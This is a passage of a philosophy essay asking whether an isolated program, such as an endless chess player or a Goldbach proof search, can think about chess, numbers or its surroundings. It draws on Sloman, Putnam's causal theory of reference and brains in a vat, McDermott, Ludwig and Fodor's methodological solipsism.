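# Whether a machine or an isolated program can think about chess, mathematics or its surroundings

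## The question, and the case of a program cut off from the world

Whether a machine can think is an old question in the philosophy of mind. A narrower question is whether a machine can think *about* something, and what would make its thought about that thing rather than about something else or nothing. Philosophers have variously proposed causal contact between the thinker and the thing, the structure inside the thinker, the shared practices of a community, and a history of learning or natural selection. The question rarely comes up in everyday talk. People say that a chess program is thinking about its next move, or that an AI system is working on a proof, without having to decide whether they mean it literally, because they can see the move on the screen and send the proof to a referee either way.

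*Virtual machines and consciousness* (Sloman and Chrisley, 2003) is mainly about consciousness, and its method is to clarify ideas about the mind by working out what software design would fit them. It also describes a part of a larger computing system that plays chess with itself for ever. Another such part might search for ever for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. Each is an *isolated process*, meaning a running program, or part of one, that receives nothing from outside and sends nothing out. The question is whether such a process is thinking about chess or numbers.

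The Goldbach example works as described only if the conjecture is still open, and in 2026 that is no longer safe to assume about any famous problem. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 100 is the sum of 3 and 97. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous claim about primes, with the help of Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and it also covers a broader "generalised" version of the hypothesis, as Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

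That still leaves Goldbach's conjecture open. Li and Liu (2026), in *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets*, write E(N) for roughly the number of even numbers up to N that break Goldbach's rule, so the conjecture amounts to E(N) = 0 for every N. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a 1992 result they cite shows that E(N) is at most a constant times √N · (log N)³. That bound grows with N, so it falls far short of showing that E(N) is always zero. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, offered a full proof in November. It comes without a computer check, and it has a visible problem because it uses induction on n for a claim about what happens as n goes to infinity. Such a claim can't hold at one n and carry over to the next.

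A process that goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for one of Goldbach's conjecture, may not run "for ever". It would stop if it found a proof, so it runs without end only if its rules allow no such proof, either because the conjecture is false or because the rules are too weak to prove it. Nobody knows whether that is so. This hardly matters for the philosophical question, because a billion years of searching is long enough, and if someone proves the conjecture, another open problem can replace it. The chess player doesn't have this problem, since it can always start another game.

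### Virtual machines and two kinds of functionalism

If someone asks why a chess program moved its king, the useful answer mentions a bishop that was attacking it, even though the computer chip contains transistors and voltages and no bishop. The bishop belongs to a *virtual machine*, a machine defined by software, whose parts are data and procedures instead of physical components. In a chess program, the parts include a stored position, a routine that lists the legal moves and another that scores them. The same virtual machine can run on very different chips. Its parts can also affect one another. For example, changing the stored position changes the list of moves. In *Virtual Machine Functionalism*, a later defence of the 2003 position, Sloman calls such processes "virtual, but real".

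Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, on this view, is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and to wanting it to stop. Anything that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in nerve cells or silicon. This leaves room for thinking machines in general, but the pain example relies on a bodily injury and a visible reaction, so it gives little guidance about states far removed from both sensory input and behavior.

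Sloman complains that most philosophers know only a textbook version of functionalism, which he calls atomic state functionalism and which describes a mind in terms of states and properties. His own version describes a mind as machinery, with many processes that run at once, at different speeds, and act on one another. One of his examples is an ordinary computer that manages files, handles security and runs a game at the same time. Another is a person's visual system during a walk through a crowded car park in the sun, with its shadows, reflections and moving shapes. If a mind is made up of many processes, it makes sense to ask about one of them by itself, including one with no connection to the rest.

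Sloman and Chrisley distinguish two kinds of functionalism. *Restricted* functionalism requires every internal state to connect, perhaps indirectly, to the inputs and outputs of the whole system. *Unrestricted* functionalism drops this requirement, so a state can qualify through its relations to other internal states. The endless chess player fails the restricted test but may pass the unrestricted one.

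Every process on a real computer draws current and warms the chip. If that were enough to "connect" it to its surroundings, the restricted version would exclude nothing. "Connect" should instead mean that the process's particular state makes a difference at the system's edge. If the process had been weighing a queen sacrifice instead of a pawn move, something there would have gone differently, or at least could have. Even this line is a bit blurry, because different calculations draw slightly different amounts of current. But in the imagined case nothing uses that difference, so it doesn't count as a signal.

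One argument that the unrestricted version is better starts with an ordinary chess program, connected to a screen and halfway through its search. Suppose it is thinking about a knight move when somebody disconnects the screen. Nothing inside the program has changed, so it would be odd if the thinking stopped at that moment.

A defender of the restricted version can fairly reply that the unplugged program still has a routine for displaying its move, and would display the move if somebody reconnected the cable. It is much like a person who works out a move in silence and never mentions it, but could have. The isolated process has no such routine. So the cable argument shows that a thought need not *reach* an output, but it doesn't show that a thought needs no possible route to one. The unplugged program has also played people in the past, which might matter too.

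The unrestricted version has its own gap. A process that shuffles a list of numbers forever also has internal states that cause one another, and few people would say that it is thinking about anything. Dropping the requirement of outside links removes an objection to the isolated chess player, but to give a reason to think that the process has thoughts, one would need to say which internal relations matter. Sloman's later account doesn't close the gap. He holds that virtual machinery can create and manipulate meaning as well as bit patterns, and that it can refer to things nearby and far away, but the means of reference he mentions are "sensory/motor channels", which the isolated process lacks.

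### Degrees of isolation

A program can lack links to the world in more than one way, and the differences matter to nearly every theory of what thoughts are about.

| Case | Links to the world | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never connected | None at any time, not even through a maker | A chess-playing routine that random copying errors happen to assemble |
| Connected once, later detached | Had links of its own and lost them | A program that played people online until someone cut the line |
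| Connected only through its designers | None of its own, but its makers knew the subject | A proof-searching program, sealed off from its first second |
| Connected by text alone | Receives and sends text | A language model that answers typed questions |
| Equipped with sensors and means of action | Perceives things and acts on them | A robot that finds cups and carries them |

The process that Sloman and Chrisley describe could belong in any of the first three rows. Somebody presumably wrote it, which would put it in the third. The case in the first row is very unlikely, but it is the clearest test, because if the accidental routine thinks about chess, then thinking about chess requires no outside link.

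A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many current models also take in images or operate other software, so they fall between the last two rows. The text-only row also includes a machine imagined by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which converses well about things it has never had contact with.

The table is not a ranking. A robot that handled cups for ten years before someone sealed it in a box has no links now, but it may still have a better claim to think about cups than a system that is now exchanging text about them. Whether it does depends on how much a system's history should count.

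### What "about" means

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, though the term has nothing special to do with intending. A worry, for example, can be about tomorrow's dentist appointment. A bruise isn't about the fall that caused it, so being caused by something isn't enough to be about it.

*Reference* is the relation between a word, symbol or thought and the thing it stands for, as the name "Everest" stands for a mountain. *Content* is what a thought represents as true. For example, the belief that a shop closes at six has a content, which turns out to be false if the door is locked at half past five.

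*Externalism* is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. Two sisters in different towns each have a tabby cat, and each thinks "the cat is hungry". Even if the cats looked identical and the sisters' brains matched in every detail, each would be thinking about her own cat, and one thought could be true while the other was false. *Internalism* is the view that what a thought is about, or an important part of it, is fixed by what is inside the thinker. A man who hears a creak at night and thinks there is a burglar downstairs will reach for the phone whether or not anybody is there. Something about his thought is the same in both cases, and it explains what he does.

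The dispute has lasted in large part because each example is convincing by itself. The isolated process is a hard case for both sides. An externalist has to explain what the process can still think about when there are no outside things for it to depend on, and an internalist has to explain what its internal workings could determine on their own.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

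People who argue about the isolated process are often answering different questions: whether it is thinking at all, what its thinking is about, and how anyone could tell.

A recent experiment shows that the answer to the second question can be wrong even when everything else is right. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a statement in Lean, labelled it as Goldbach's conjecture and proved it. All six checking programs accepted the proof, but the statement contained a deliberate flaw. It should have required two primes that add up to exactly the target number, but it only required that their sum minus the target be zero, using a kind of subtraction that stops at zero. By that arithmetic 6 minus 20 is 0, so the primes 3 and 3 pass as an answer for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Karazoupis then checked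 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, and 3 and 3 was the wrong answer for 999,997 of them.

Every step of that proof is valid, but it does not prove Goldbach's conjecture. The mistake is easy to describe because people who know the conjecture can compare the formal statement with it. If an isolated process runs the same search with the faulty subtraction in its rules, is it trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture and failing, or is it correctly solving a different, less interesting problem? For a human student, the answer would depend on what she meant to prove. It isn't clear that anything about the process, besides the rules it runs, could settle the question.

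The process that plays chess for ever and the process that shuffles a list for ever both produce no output, so an outside observer couldn't tell them apart. An engineer with access to the running system might be able to, by tracing what each one does, but that would still leave the first question unanswered. The lack of output shouldn't count for much, because a process might have thoughts that nobody can detect. Output doesn't guarantee thinking either, since a recording of a grandmaster's commentary is full of talk about chess but nothing in the recording is thinking.

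### Why the subject matter makes a difference

The answer probably differs for chess, mathematics and the physical environment, because they are such different kinds of thing. People made chess by laying down rules. A bishop is whatever moves as the rules let bishops move, so a bottle top can replace a missing piece. There is therefore no bishop in the outside world that an isolated program would need contact with, and the program may already contain everything it needs to think about chess, unless rules need a community to keep them.

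Numbers are different, since nobody decided that 97 would be prime. But on the usual view, numbers are abstract objects, with no location and no effects. If thinking about something required causal contact with it, number theorists couldn't think about numbers either, so lack of contact can't be what separates the sealed program from them. Something else might, such as a childhood spent counting apples, or colleagues who point out mistakes.

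An isolated process seems least able to think about its environment, because an environment consists of particular things. Even if the process happened to contain a perfect description of a kettle, that description would fit thousands of kettles. A woman who wonders whether she left her kettle on is thinking about one of them, presumably because it is the one she has been filling every morning. A process that was never connected to anything has no comparable tie to any kettle. The answer is less clear for a process that once had a camera pointed at her kettle and was later disconnected.

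## Causal contact with the things thought about

In "Brains in a Vat", the opening chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can refer to or think about anything outside themselves without some causal connection to it, however good the words or pictures in their head may be. A woman who wonders about her kettle has roughly this kind of connection, because she has lifted it, filled it and heard it boil. If Putnam is right, a process that has never had outside links can't think about her kettle, or about kettles in general.

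### From an ant's track to a talking machine

Putnam's argument has four steps:

1. A physical mark doesn't stand for anything merely because of its shape.
2. The same goes for a mental image, or a sentence that runs through someone's head.
3. Rules for producing the right words at the right moment don't help, so long as they only connect words with other words.
4. Reference therefore needs a real relation between the thinker and the thing, and causal contact is the only serious candidate.

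Hilary Putnam starts with an ant that crawls across a beach and leaves a track that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn him, even if its track exactly matches a portrait somebody once made on the same beach. Words are even less able to represent things by themselves, because most of them don't resemble what they stand for.

A real portrait has somebody's thoughts behind it, but Putnam argues that thoughts aren't about things all by themselves either. He calls the opposing view "magical" because it doesn't explain how a thought comes to be about its object. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Ludwig, 1992) sets out his counterexamples in detail. In one, someone on a planet without trees finds a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has made a perfect picture of a tree. The finder now has a mental image exactly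 like a human's image of a tree, but on Putnam's view it is an image only of the odd thing on the paper, whatever that is, and not of a tree. In another, a person learns a Japanese speech by sound alone and repeats it silently, perhaps with a feeling of understanding induced by a hypnotist. The right words go through this person's mind, but they don't refer to anything.

The Japanese speaker may only lack skill with the words, so Putnam adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Putnam uses his version, the *Turing Test for Reference*, to ask whether a machine that does well at the game refers to what it talks about. His machine has no sense organs or limbs, and its program has no provision for using any. It can "discourse beautifully" about the scenery of New England, but it wouldn't recognise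 an apple tree or a cow if one stood in front of it.

Human talk has entry and exit links to the world. Seeing apples leads people to say "I see an apple", and deciding "I am going to buy some apples" leads them to the shop. The machine has neither kind of link, so Putnam regards its conversation as "syntactic play", a game with the forms of words.

The machine has one connection with apples, because the people who programmed it had seen and eaten them. Putnam finds this connection too weak for two reasons. The same machine could have existed, by an extremely unlikely accident, in a world that never had apples. More importantly for him, if every apple vanished tomorrow, the machine would talk about them exactly as before. He adds that two such machines, coupled together, could go on fooling each other forever after the rest of the world had disappeared. The pair would then be an isolated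 process, like the endless chess player.

The fact that the machine could have come about by accident is weak evidence that it doesn't refer to apples. An exact copy of Putnam could also have come together by accident in a world without apples, and nobody would conclude from this that the real Putnam never referred to apples. Whether the machine refers to them presumably depends on how it actually came about, not how it might have. The point about vanishing apples is harder to assess, because it depends on how one explains reference to things that no longer exist, such as dodos.

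### Twin Earth and chains of names

The idea that surroundings help to fix reference was already familiar by 1981, partly through Putnam's own work. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) he imagined Twin Earth, a planet like this one except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different, complicated formula that he shortened to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could have told the two liquids apart, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "water". Nothing in their heads differs in any way that matters (their bodies would contain different liquids, but the example also works with a substance the body doesn't contain). Putnam holds that the first man's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If the first man travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid in a glass "water", he would be mistaken, though he would have no way to find out.

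Like the two sisters with their tabby cats, the men are alike inside but refer to different things. Both men have plenty of liquid around them, so the example doesn't show that a thinker with no surroundings refers to nothing. The men also still share a stock idea of water as a clear liquid that people drink. Ludwig points out that the 1981 argument is more sweeping, since it applies to every concept of the outside world and so affects any such stock idea too.

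Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan made a similar case about names, against the older view that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind. On their view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains, a name designates whatever it has a suitable causal link to, and speakers need no description that singles the bearer out. Somebody first gives the name to a person or place, and other people pick it up from one another. A boy who half listens in class may remember only that Hypatia was "some Greek mathematician", which fits many people, but when he asks his mother how Hypatia died, he is asking about Hypatia.

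Chains like this are awkward for Putnam's verdict that the New England machine does not refer. Its programmers typed in the word "Vermont", which they had learned from teachers and maps, and the chain runs back through those to whoever named the place. The boy couldn't recognise Hypatia any more than the machine could recognise Vermont, so a failure to recognise the thing named can't explain why he refers and the machine does not.

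One possible answer is that each person in Kripke's chain has to *intend* to use the name as the previous person did, and it isn't obvious that a machine can intend this. Putnam's wording suggests another, since he requires causal contact with the thing itself *or with things in terms of which it can be described*. The boy has met women, teachers and sums, and can describe Hypatia in terms of them. Under the same clause, people can think about unicorns, or about the far side of a planet nobody has visited. The requirement is therefore much milder than "no contact, no reference", because a thinker needs causal contact with some things but not with everything it thinks about.

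### The brain in a vat

Putnam applies this requirement to thinkers whose inner lives are as rich as anyone's. He imagines a universe containing only brains in a vat of nutrients and the automatic machinery that tends them. The machinery gives the brains a shared hallucination of an ordinary world. Nobody built the machinery, and the brains have never been anywhere else, so they have no causal connection to trees, even through a designer.

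Putnam denies that a brain in this vat is thinking about trees when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me". He says its word "tree" might refer instead to trees "in the image", meaning in the hallucination; to the electrical impulses that produce the tree experience; or to the features of the computer program responsible for those impulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* favors the program features, because they regularly cause the brain to use the word, just as trees cause people to use it. On any of the three readings, the brain's thought is usually true. The brain is therefore usually right about its very odd surroundings, rather than massively deceived as one would expect.

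Putnam concluded that we can know we aren't such brains. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, gives a simple version of the argument. In my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in a vat, but in the language of the vat brains it doesn't, because they have no suitable contact with real brains or real vats. So my language isn't theirs, and I am not one of them. Wright thinks the argument is sound but doesn't remove the sceptical worry in the way one would like.

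The proof needs less than a full causal theory of reference. Wright says it is enough if causation is a *constraint* in cases like this one, so that "elephant" wouldn't refer to elephants unless real elephants had something to do with people's use of the word. This constraint leaves open what else reference requires, and whether numbers, which cause nothing, need a different account. Such a constraint is also enough to address the question about isolated processes.

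The causal constraint is a serious obstacle for an isolated process, though not in every respect. The encyclopedia also describes a brain that a computer stimulates at random, so nothing in its surroundings regularly occurs with its word "tree". An externalist would say that its words refer to nothing. An isolated process gets no stimulation at all, so its symbols can hardly refer to outside things through regular causes.

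If a vat brain's word can refer to a feature of a computer program, nothing obvious stops an isolated program's symbols from referring to features of the program itself. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman proposed that a symbol in a simple computer refers to an object, such as a location in memory, if it makes the computer's activities relate to or involve that object. This contact is causal and direct. A causal requirement on reference therefore doesn't rule out all thought in an isolated process, and it may not limit the process if everything it needs to think about is already in its memory.

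### Would a camera be enough?

Adding a camera to the New England machine would not by itself put the machine in touch with apples, because its program has no way to use the signal. The same is true of a house with a webcam on the roof.

The program would have to use what the camera supplies. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols?*, McDermott's contribution to a 1983 panel, works out what that might involve. In his example, a car approaches a robot. The robot's sensors produce the symbol CAR-COMING, its program infers SHOULD-DO JUMP, and its motors make it jump. As pure symbols, the symbols could mean almost anything. McDermott offers a reading on which CAR-COMING means that rice pudding is present and SHOULD-DO JUMP means that his mother is standing on her head.

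The pudding reading fails because the robot doesn't work properly under it, since its sensors would be reporting pudding when there was only a car. For McDermott, a reading is acceptable only if it makes the sensors' reports usually true, the program's inferences tend to lead from truths to truths, and the motors tend to do what the symbols specify. He expects every robot to have one standard reading that meets these conditions, apart from unimportant variants.

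I think those variants sometimes matter. The symbol CAR-COMING is correlated with cars, but also with a certain pattern of light at the lens and a certain pattern of charge on the sensor behind it. These are much like the candidates for what the vat brain's "tree" refers to, and the camera doesn't settle which one is right. The jump helps a bit, since getting out of the way makes sense if a car is coming but not if a pattern of light is. So exit links help settle what the symbol refers to in a way that entry links alone can't. But that reasoning assumes that the robot is supposed to avoid being hit, and it isn't clear what in the robot, as opposed to its designer, makes that so.

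McDermott also cautions against hoping that a camera will finally "connect" a symbol with its object. He says the interpretation of a robot's symbols is a tool that people use to explain the robot, and it plays no part in how the robot runs. He thinks the difference between knowing something only by name and really knowing it is an illusion. In his example, a castaway comes home after twenty years and hears everyone blame their troubles on someone called Reagan. He learns a few facts, sees the man on television, and at some point feels that he now knows who Reagan is. McDermott thinks the castaway has only been gathering information, and that there is no moment at which contact begins.

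### Things that are far away, past or extinct

If contact can be this gradual, it may also be very indirect. Dodos died out in the seventeenth century, but people still talk about them. If thinkers had to be sensitive to the *continued* existence of what they think about, no one today could think about dodos or Julius Caesar. Putnam can't want that, so his objection that the machine would go on talking in the same way if apples vanished needs some revision.

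He might require only that the things once affected what is said about them. People talk about dodos because sailors saw and described them. But the New England machine also meets this requirement. It talks about apples because its programmers saw and described them, and if apples had been blue, the programmers would presumably have made it say so.

A stricter repair requires that the thinker still be open to correction. Someone with wrong ideas about dodos can go to a museum and look at a skeleton. The machine can't, but it reads what people type. To pass for human, it has to respond sensibly when the judge types that all the orchards died in the spring. Its talk about apples would then change after apples vanished, provided somebody told it, and people who live far from any orchard would also have to be told. So Putnam's claim that the conversation would go on unchanged holds only for a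 machine that nobody informs, or for one that doesn't converse well.

This doesn't prove that the machine refers to apples, but it suggests that lack of sensitivity isn't the real problem. The problem is more likely that the machine has access only to text. A historian can't compare a claim about Caesar with Caesar, but she can compare it with a coin in her hand, while the machine can compare text only with more text. Whether this difference rules out reference matters a good deal for language models, which learn from text written by people who have eaten apples.

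Sloman thought that a program could think about the world without perceiving it directly. He describes two programs, P1 and P2. P1 has television cameras, mechanical arms and a terminal for exchanging text. P2 is the same program without the parts that handle the cameras and arms, and it has only the terminal. P2 can learn about the world only from what people tell it, whereas P1 can also look, but Sloman holds that P2 can think about the same world, "like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen". He also compares P2 to palaeontologists, who know prehistoric animals through fossils. Fossils and typed sentences are both indirect causal links to the things thought about.

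P2 closely resembles Putnam's machine, yet Sloman and Putnam reach opposite verdicts. They may not be judging the same machine. Putnam says that his converses well but says almost nothing about what goes on inside it. Sloman requires P2's internal symbols and procedures to be rich enough to support seeing and acting, even though P2 does neither. He too distrusts a program that takes its replies from an enormous table prepared in advance, since it would fail on any question its author hadn't foreseen. Sloman could agree with Putnam if Putnam had such a table in mind, but if Putnam had P2 in mind, they disagree about whether a rich inner structure and a thin causal link can together substitute for seeing and acting.

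The comparison with a blind and paralysed person makes P2's case look stronger than it is. Such a person can hear, and probably feels warmth, hunger and the weight of a blanket. P2 has no equivalent of these, and a person who lacked all of them from birth would be a much less persuasive example. Still, the link through other speakers seems to matter, since much of what anyone knows about Vermont or electrons came from other people.

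### When the links are gone

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article considers a person who has spoken English all her life and whose brain somebody removed last night. Her word "tree" still refers to trees this morning, so Putnam's proof can't show that you aren't in her situation. (For the same reason it wouldn't comfort anyone who was worried about that.)

It is less clear what her words would mean if she stayed in the vat for thirty years. On the account Ludwig draws from Putnam's remarks, a word means what has usually caused people to apply it. "Desk" means desk and not diode because desks have usually been there when people applied the word to something nearby. After thirty years of computer-made experiences, program features would have caused far more of her uses of "tree" than trees ever did. Her word might then have come to mean those program features instead of trees, without her noticing.

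A sealed-off program faces no such rival, because cutting its cable stops the old causes without introducing new ones. If past contact fixes what its symbols refer to, they should keep their reference for as long as the program keeps the relevant records. In this respect, the robot that handled cups for ten years before someone shut it in a box is better placed than the brain. Its beliefs will go out of date, since it may still represent a cup as whole after somebody has broken it. But an outdated belief is still about the original cup, or it couldn't be wrong about it. The robot can't, however, start thinking about a particular cup that arrived after the box closed.

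All this relies on history, which not everyone thinks should count. Sloman (2002), in *Getting meaning off the ground*, a set of lecture slides he later revised, holds that how a machine came to exist is irrelevant to what it does now, so a system assembled by random events would support the same states and processes as one produced by evolution. Two sealed programs that are identical in every bit run in exactly the same way, even if only one of them ever had a camera pointed at the woman's kettle. If only the present counts, neither can be thinking about her kettle in particular, since the one that never had the camera plainly isn't.

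That would be a strange result for the program with the history. One can avoid it and still agree with Sloman about machinery by holding that being about this kettle is a relation between the program and the kettle, not something the machinery does. Two identical programs can differ in their relations, just as two identical photographs can show different twins.

### What an unconnected thinker could still think

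If causal contact is necessary, a process that never had links of any kind to things outside itself can't think about them. Two people who knew Putnam's argument well had doubts about whether such contact is necessary.

The computer scientist John McCarthy heard Putnam lecture on this material and wrote to him in 1979 to say he wasn't convinced that there was a real problem about reference. He pointed to code-breaking, where, as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a coded message with two different lengthy readings unless the key was about as long as the message. Putnam had apparently spoken of something that could be read as about either prime numbers or apple trees, and McCarthy doubted that any serious example existed. He thought that with enough symbols, there will almost never be more than one reading that fits.

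This is a good point against the idea that a large system of symbols could be about anything at all. But code-breakers usually know that the hidden message is in German, say, and can reject a reading because it isn't German, which he doesn't mention. The symbols in an isolated process have no known language to be decoded into, so one would first have to say what makes a reading acceptable. McDermott used sensors and motors for that purpose, and the process has neither. Even a perfect fit couldn't separate two things that are exactly alike, so text that fits H₂O and XYZ equally well won't be about one rather than the other, however much of it there is.

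McCarthy also thought that an intelligent program should accept names for things it doesn't yet know and may learn more about later. A child can hear a rhyme about the lion and the unicorn and find out only afterwards that one of them is a real animal. This idea is close to Kripke's picture of names and may be the more useful half of the letter, but it requires someone to give the program the names.

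Ludwig, writing a decade after Putnam's book, accepts that we couldn't be brains in a vat of Putnam's kind if the causal premise were true, but he attacks the support for that premise. One of his arguments concerns self-knowledge. Putnam assumes that a vat brain's inner life could seem just like mine from the inside while our thoughts differ in content. Ludwig objects that I know what I am thinking by introspection, so if introspection can't distinguish the two contents, I don't know what I am thinking, which is absurd. And if Putnam gives up the assumption that the inner lives match, his examples of the tree picture and the Japanese speech no longer support the premise.

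Wright gives a possible answer, though to a different critic. I can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" names the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. Similarly, I can know that I am thinking about snow without any further way to identify snow, because my thought about that thought gets its content from the same surroundings. This seems right to me. Either way, the argument from introspection has little force when applied to a chess program, because the case that it has thoughts doesn't depend on its ability to introspect.

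Ludwig's other main objection applies directly to isolated processes. Suppose I think "the bald man in the corner is a spy", and the corner is empty. There is nobody I am thinking about. But I am certainly thinking something, and it is just what I would have thought if he had been there. Putnam's examples, Ludwig argues, show at most that a thinker without contact can't think about any *particular* existing thing. They don't show that it can't have the general idea of a tree. On this view the vat brain means what everyone means by "There's a tree", and it is wrong, because there isn't one. (Ludwig also remarks that causal theories are no less "magical" than their rivals, since nobody has explained why being caused by a thing should make a thought be about it. I think he is right, but that is a complaint about every theory in the field.)

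Sloman's 1985 position is similar but more restrictive. He says that without causal connections, a thinker could have only "existentially quantified" thoughts, of the form "there is something that is such and such". It could think that there is a stone fortress beside a river, with ravens in it. It couldn't think about the Tower of London, however many details it added, because even a perfect description can't single out one particular object. It couldn't think about magnetism either, because magnetism is a specific property found in our world, not just any property with a similar description. Its general thoughts would be about an abstract possible world, perhaps a more general version of ours, rather than our actual world. Sloman's unconnected thinker therefore has no beliefs about its surroundings, whereas Ludwig's vat brain has false ones.

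Sloman holds that causal links help pin reference down to this world but never remove all ambiguity. A system's structure gives its symbols a partly indefinite meaning, and links to the world make that meaning more definite. His later slides call this "tethering". P1 has many tethers, P2 has few, and an isolated process has none, although its symbols needn't be meaningless as a result.

I am not sure that an isolated process is as far removed from this world as Sloman suggests. Even if it receives no signals, it runs on a particular chip in this world and is in causal contact with its own parts. If it could think of itself, it could also think "there is something that built *this*" or "there is something on which *this* is running". Those thoughts would be about the actual world, and each would pick out a particular object if only one thing fitted its description. But to think them, the process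 would need some idea of itself as a thing with a place in a larger world, and neither the endless chess player nor the searcher for Goldbach's proof has any use for that idea.

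## Explaining a mind without reference to the world: methodological solipsism

Putnam's causal requirement concerns what a thought is about, but we may not need to know that to explain what a thinker does next. A man who hears a creak at night reaches for the phone whether or not there is a burglar, so we can explain why he does it without mentioning a burglar. *Methodological solipsism* is the policy of explaining a whole mind by its internal states alone, ignoring whether and how they connect to the world. If the policy works anywhere, it should work for an isolated process, which has only internal states.

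### From Putnam's complaint to Fodor's policy

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam opposed what he called methodological solipsism, the assumption that no genuine psychological state requires anyone or anything to exist besides the person who is in it. He called states that meet this condition *narrow* and all others *wide*. Jealousy, as people ordinarily speak of it, is wide, because a man can't be jealous of his neighbour unless he has a neighbour. A psychologist who allows only narrow states has to replace jealousy with a state the man could also be in if he had imagined his rival. Putnam thought three centuries of failure in this kind of psychology counted heavily against the assumption.

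The philosopher Jerry Fodor adopted the name for a policy he defended in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. Fodor supposed that the three centuries of failure Putnam described must include everybody from Locke and Kant to Freud and Chomsky, and replied, "I should have such failures."

Fodor starts from a view that he thinks most cognitive psychologists share. On this view, to believe that Marvin is melancholy is to have an internal representation with that content and to be related to it in the way that makes it a belief rather than, say, a hope. Thinking consists of operations on such representations. Fodor adds the *formality condition*, under which these operations depend only on a representation's form, roughly its shape or the arrangement of its parts, and never on its truth or reference.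 A pocket calculator, for example, carries the 1 because of the pattern of digits, and would do the same whatever the digits stood for, or if they stood for nothing.

Fodor admits that he can't define "form" exactly. Grammar is his main example, but rotating a mental picture would also count, and a picture has no obvious grammar. Still, the condition has strong consequences. Two beliefs can differ in content only if the representations involved differ in form. There also can't be a psychology of knowledge, since nobody can know what isn't so. Strictly, there can't be a psychology of seeing either, since Macbeth can't see a dagger that isn't there, so psychologists can study only his belief and his experience.

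One of Fodor's arguments for methodological solipsism is that people act on things *as they represent them*. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. Saying that he wanted to marry Jocasta explains the courtship, because that is how he thought of her. Saying that he wanted to marry his mother refers to the same woman but would lead us to expect quite different behavior.

Fodor also considers what it would be like for a mental process to respond to truth itself. He compares the instruction "do this if it is raining, *whether or not you believe it is raining*" to the advice to buy low and sell high. We know what following it would amount to, but that doesn't help, because once we have done all we can to find out whether it is raining, we can do nothing more to make our action depend on whether it really is. This seems right, but it applies just as much to a farmer standing in the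 rain as to a sealed program, so it can't show that being sealed off makes no difference to what a thinker thinks about.

### SHRDLU and the baseball machine

Fodor's best-known illustration is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. It could arrange imaginary blocks on request, report where they were, remember where they had been, plan how to build something and discuss all this in more or less ordinary English. Winograd had set up the machine's memory to hold the data it would have held if there had been real blocks to perceive and move. Fodor calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot" and concludes that all of its beliefs are false and that this makes no difference to how it runs.

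Fodor also describes a machine programmed to answer baseball questions. When someone types in a question about which pitcher won the most games, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor denies that the machine has referred to Roberts or answered a question *about* baseball. The programmer may read the printout as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to that interpretation.

These two verdicts don't fit together well. A belief can be false only if it has a content, so if all of SHRDLU's beliefs are false, its symbols must already be about blocks in some general way. If its symbols are like the baseball machine's, and mean something only to the programmer, then SHRDLU has no beliefs of its own, true or false. Putnam's treatment of the brain in a vat suggests a third answer, that SHRDLU's word "block" refers to the stored data that regularly prompt it, and most of its reports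 are true. The program runs the same way on all three readings, so someone who looks only at what the formality condition allows can't choose between them. Fodor probably didn't intend the remark about false beliefs to carry much weight, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof that an isolated program has thoughts about blocks.

### Waiting for the other sciences

Fodor accepts that there is more to a thought than its form. When he thinks about Robin Roberts, he says, something about how the two of them are placed in the world must make it a thought about Roberts. A *naturalistic* psychology would study such relations between thoughts and things. He thinks this kind of psychology is possible in principle, but argues that nobody will ever produce it.

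Fodor argues roughly that a science of these relations would need laws connecting thinkers with the objects of their thoughts. To state a law about an object, one has to describe it in terms that appear in laws. "What Granny likes with her herring" describes salt, but no law of nature uses that description, and Fodor doubts that any uses the word "salt" either. The right description is something like "NaCl", which chemists had to discover. Since people can think about anything, psychologists would have to wait until every other science had finished, and Fodor asks, "who wants to wait forever?" The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had said much the same about word meanings in 1933, when he argued that chemistry could define "salt" but no science was in a position to define "love".

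This is a lot to require of naturalistic psychology. One can explain how a postal service works without describing every addressee, and perhaps one can say what relation makes a thought be about a thing and leave chemists to discover what the thing is made of. Fodor allows that "'salt' refers to whatever it refers to" may be good enough for some kinds of semantics, but he insists that a psychology with proper laws needs more. Even if he is right, his conclusion concerns only what researchers can hope to achieve. He adds that he isn't arguing for solipsism and doesn't doubt that he sometimes thinks about Roberts.

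### Method, content and reference

People who discuss the policy often run together three claims, which concern method, content and reference:

- Method: psychologists may ignore reference when they explain how thoughts lead to other thoughts and to behavior.
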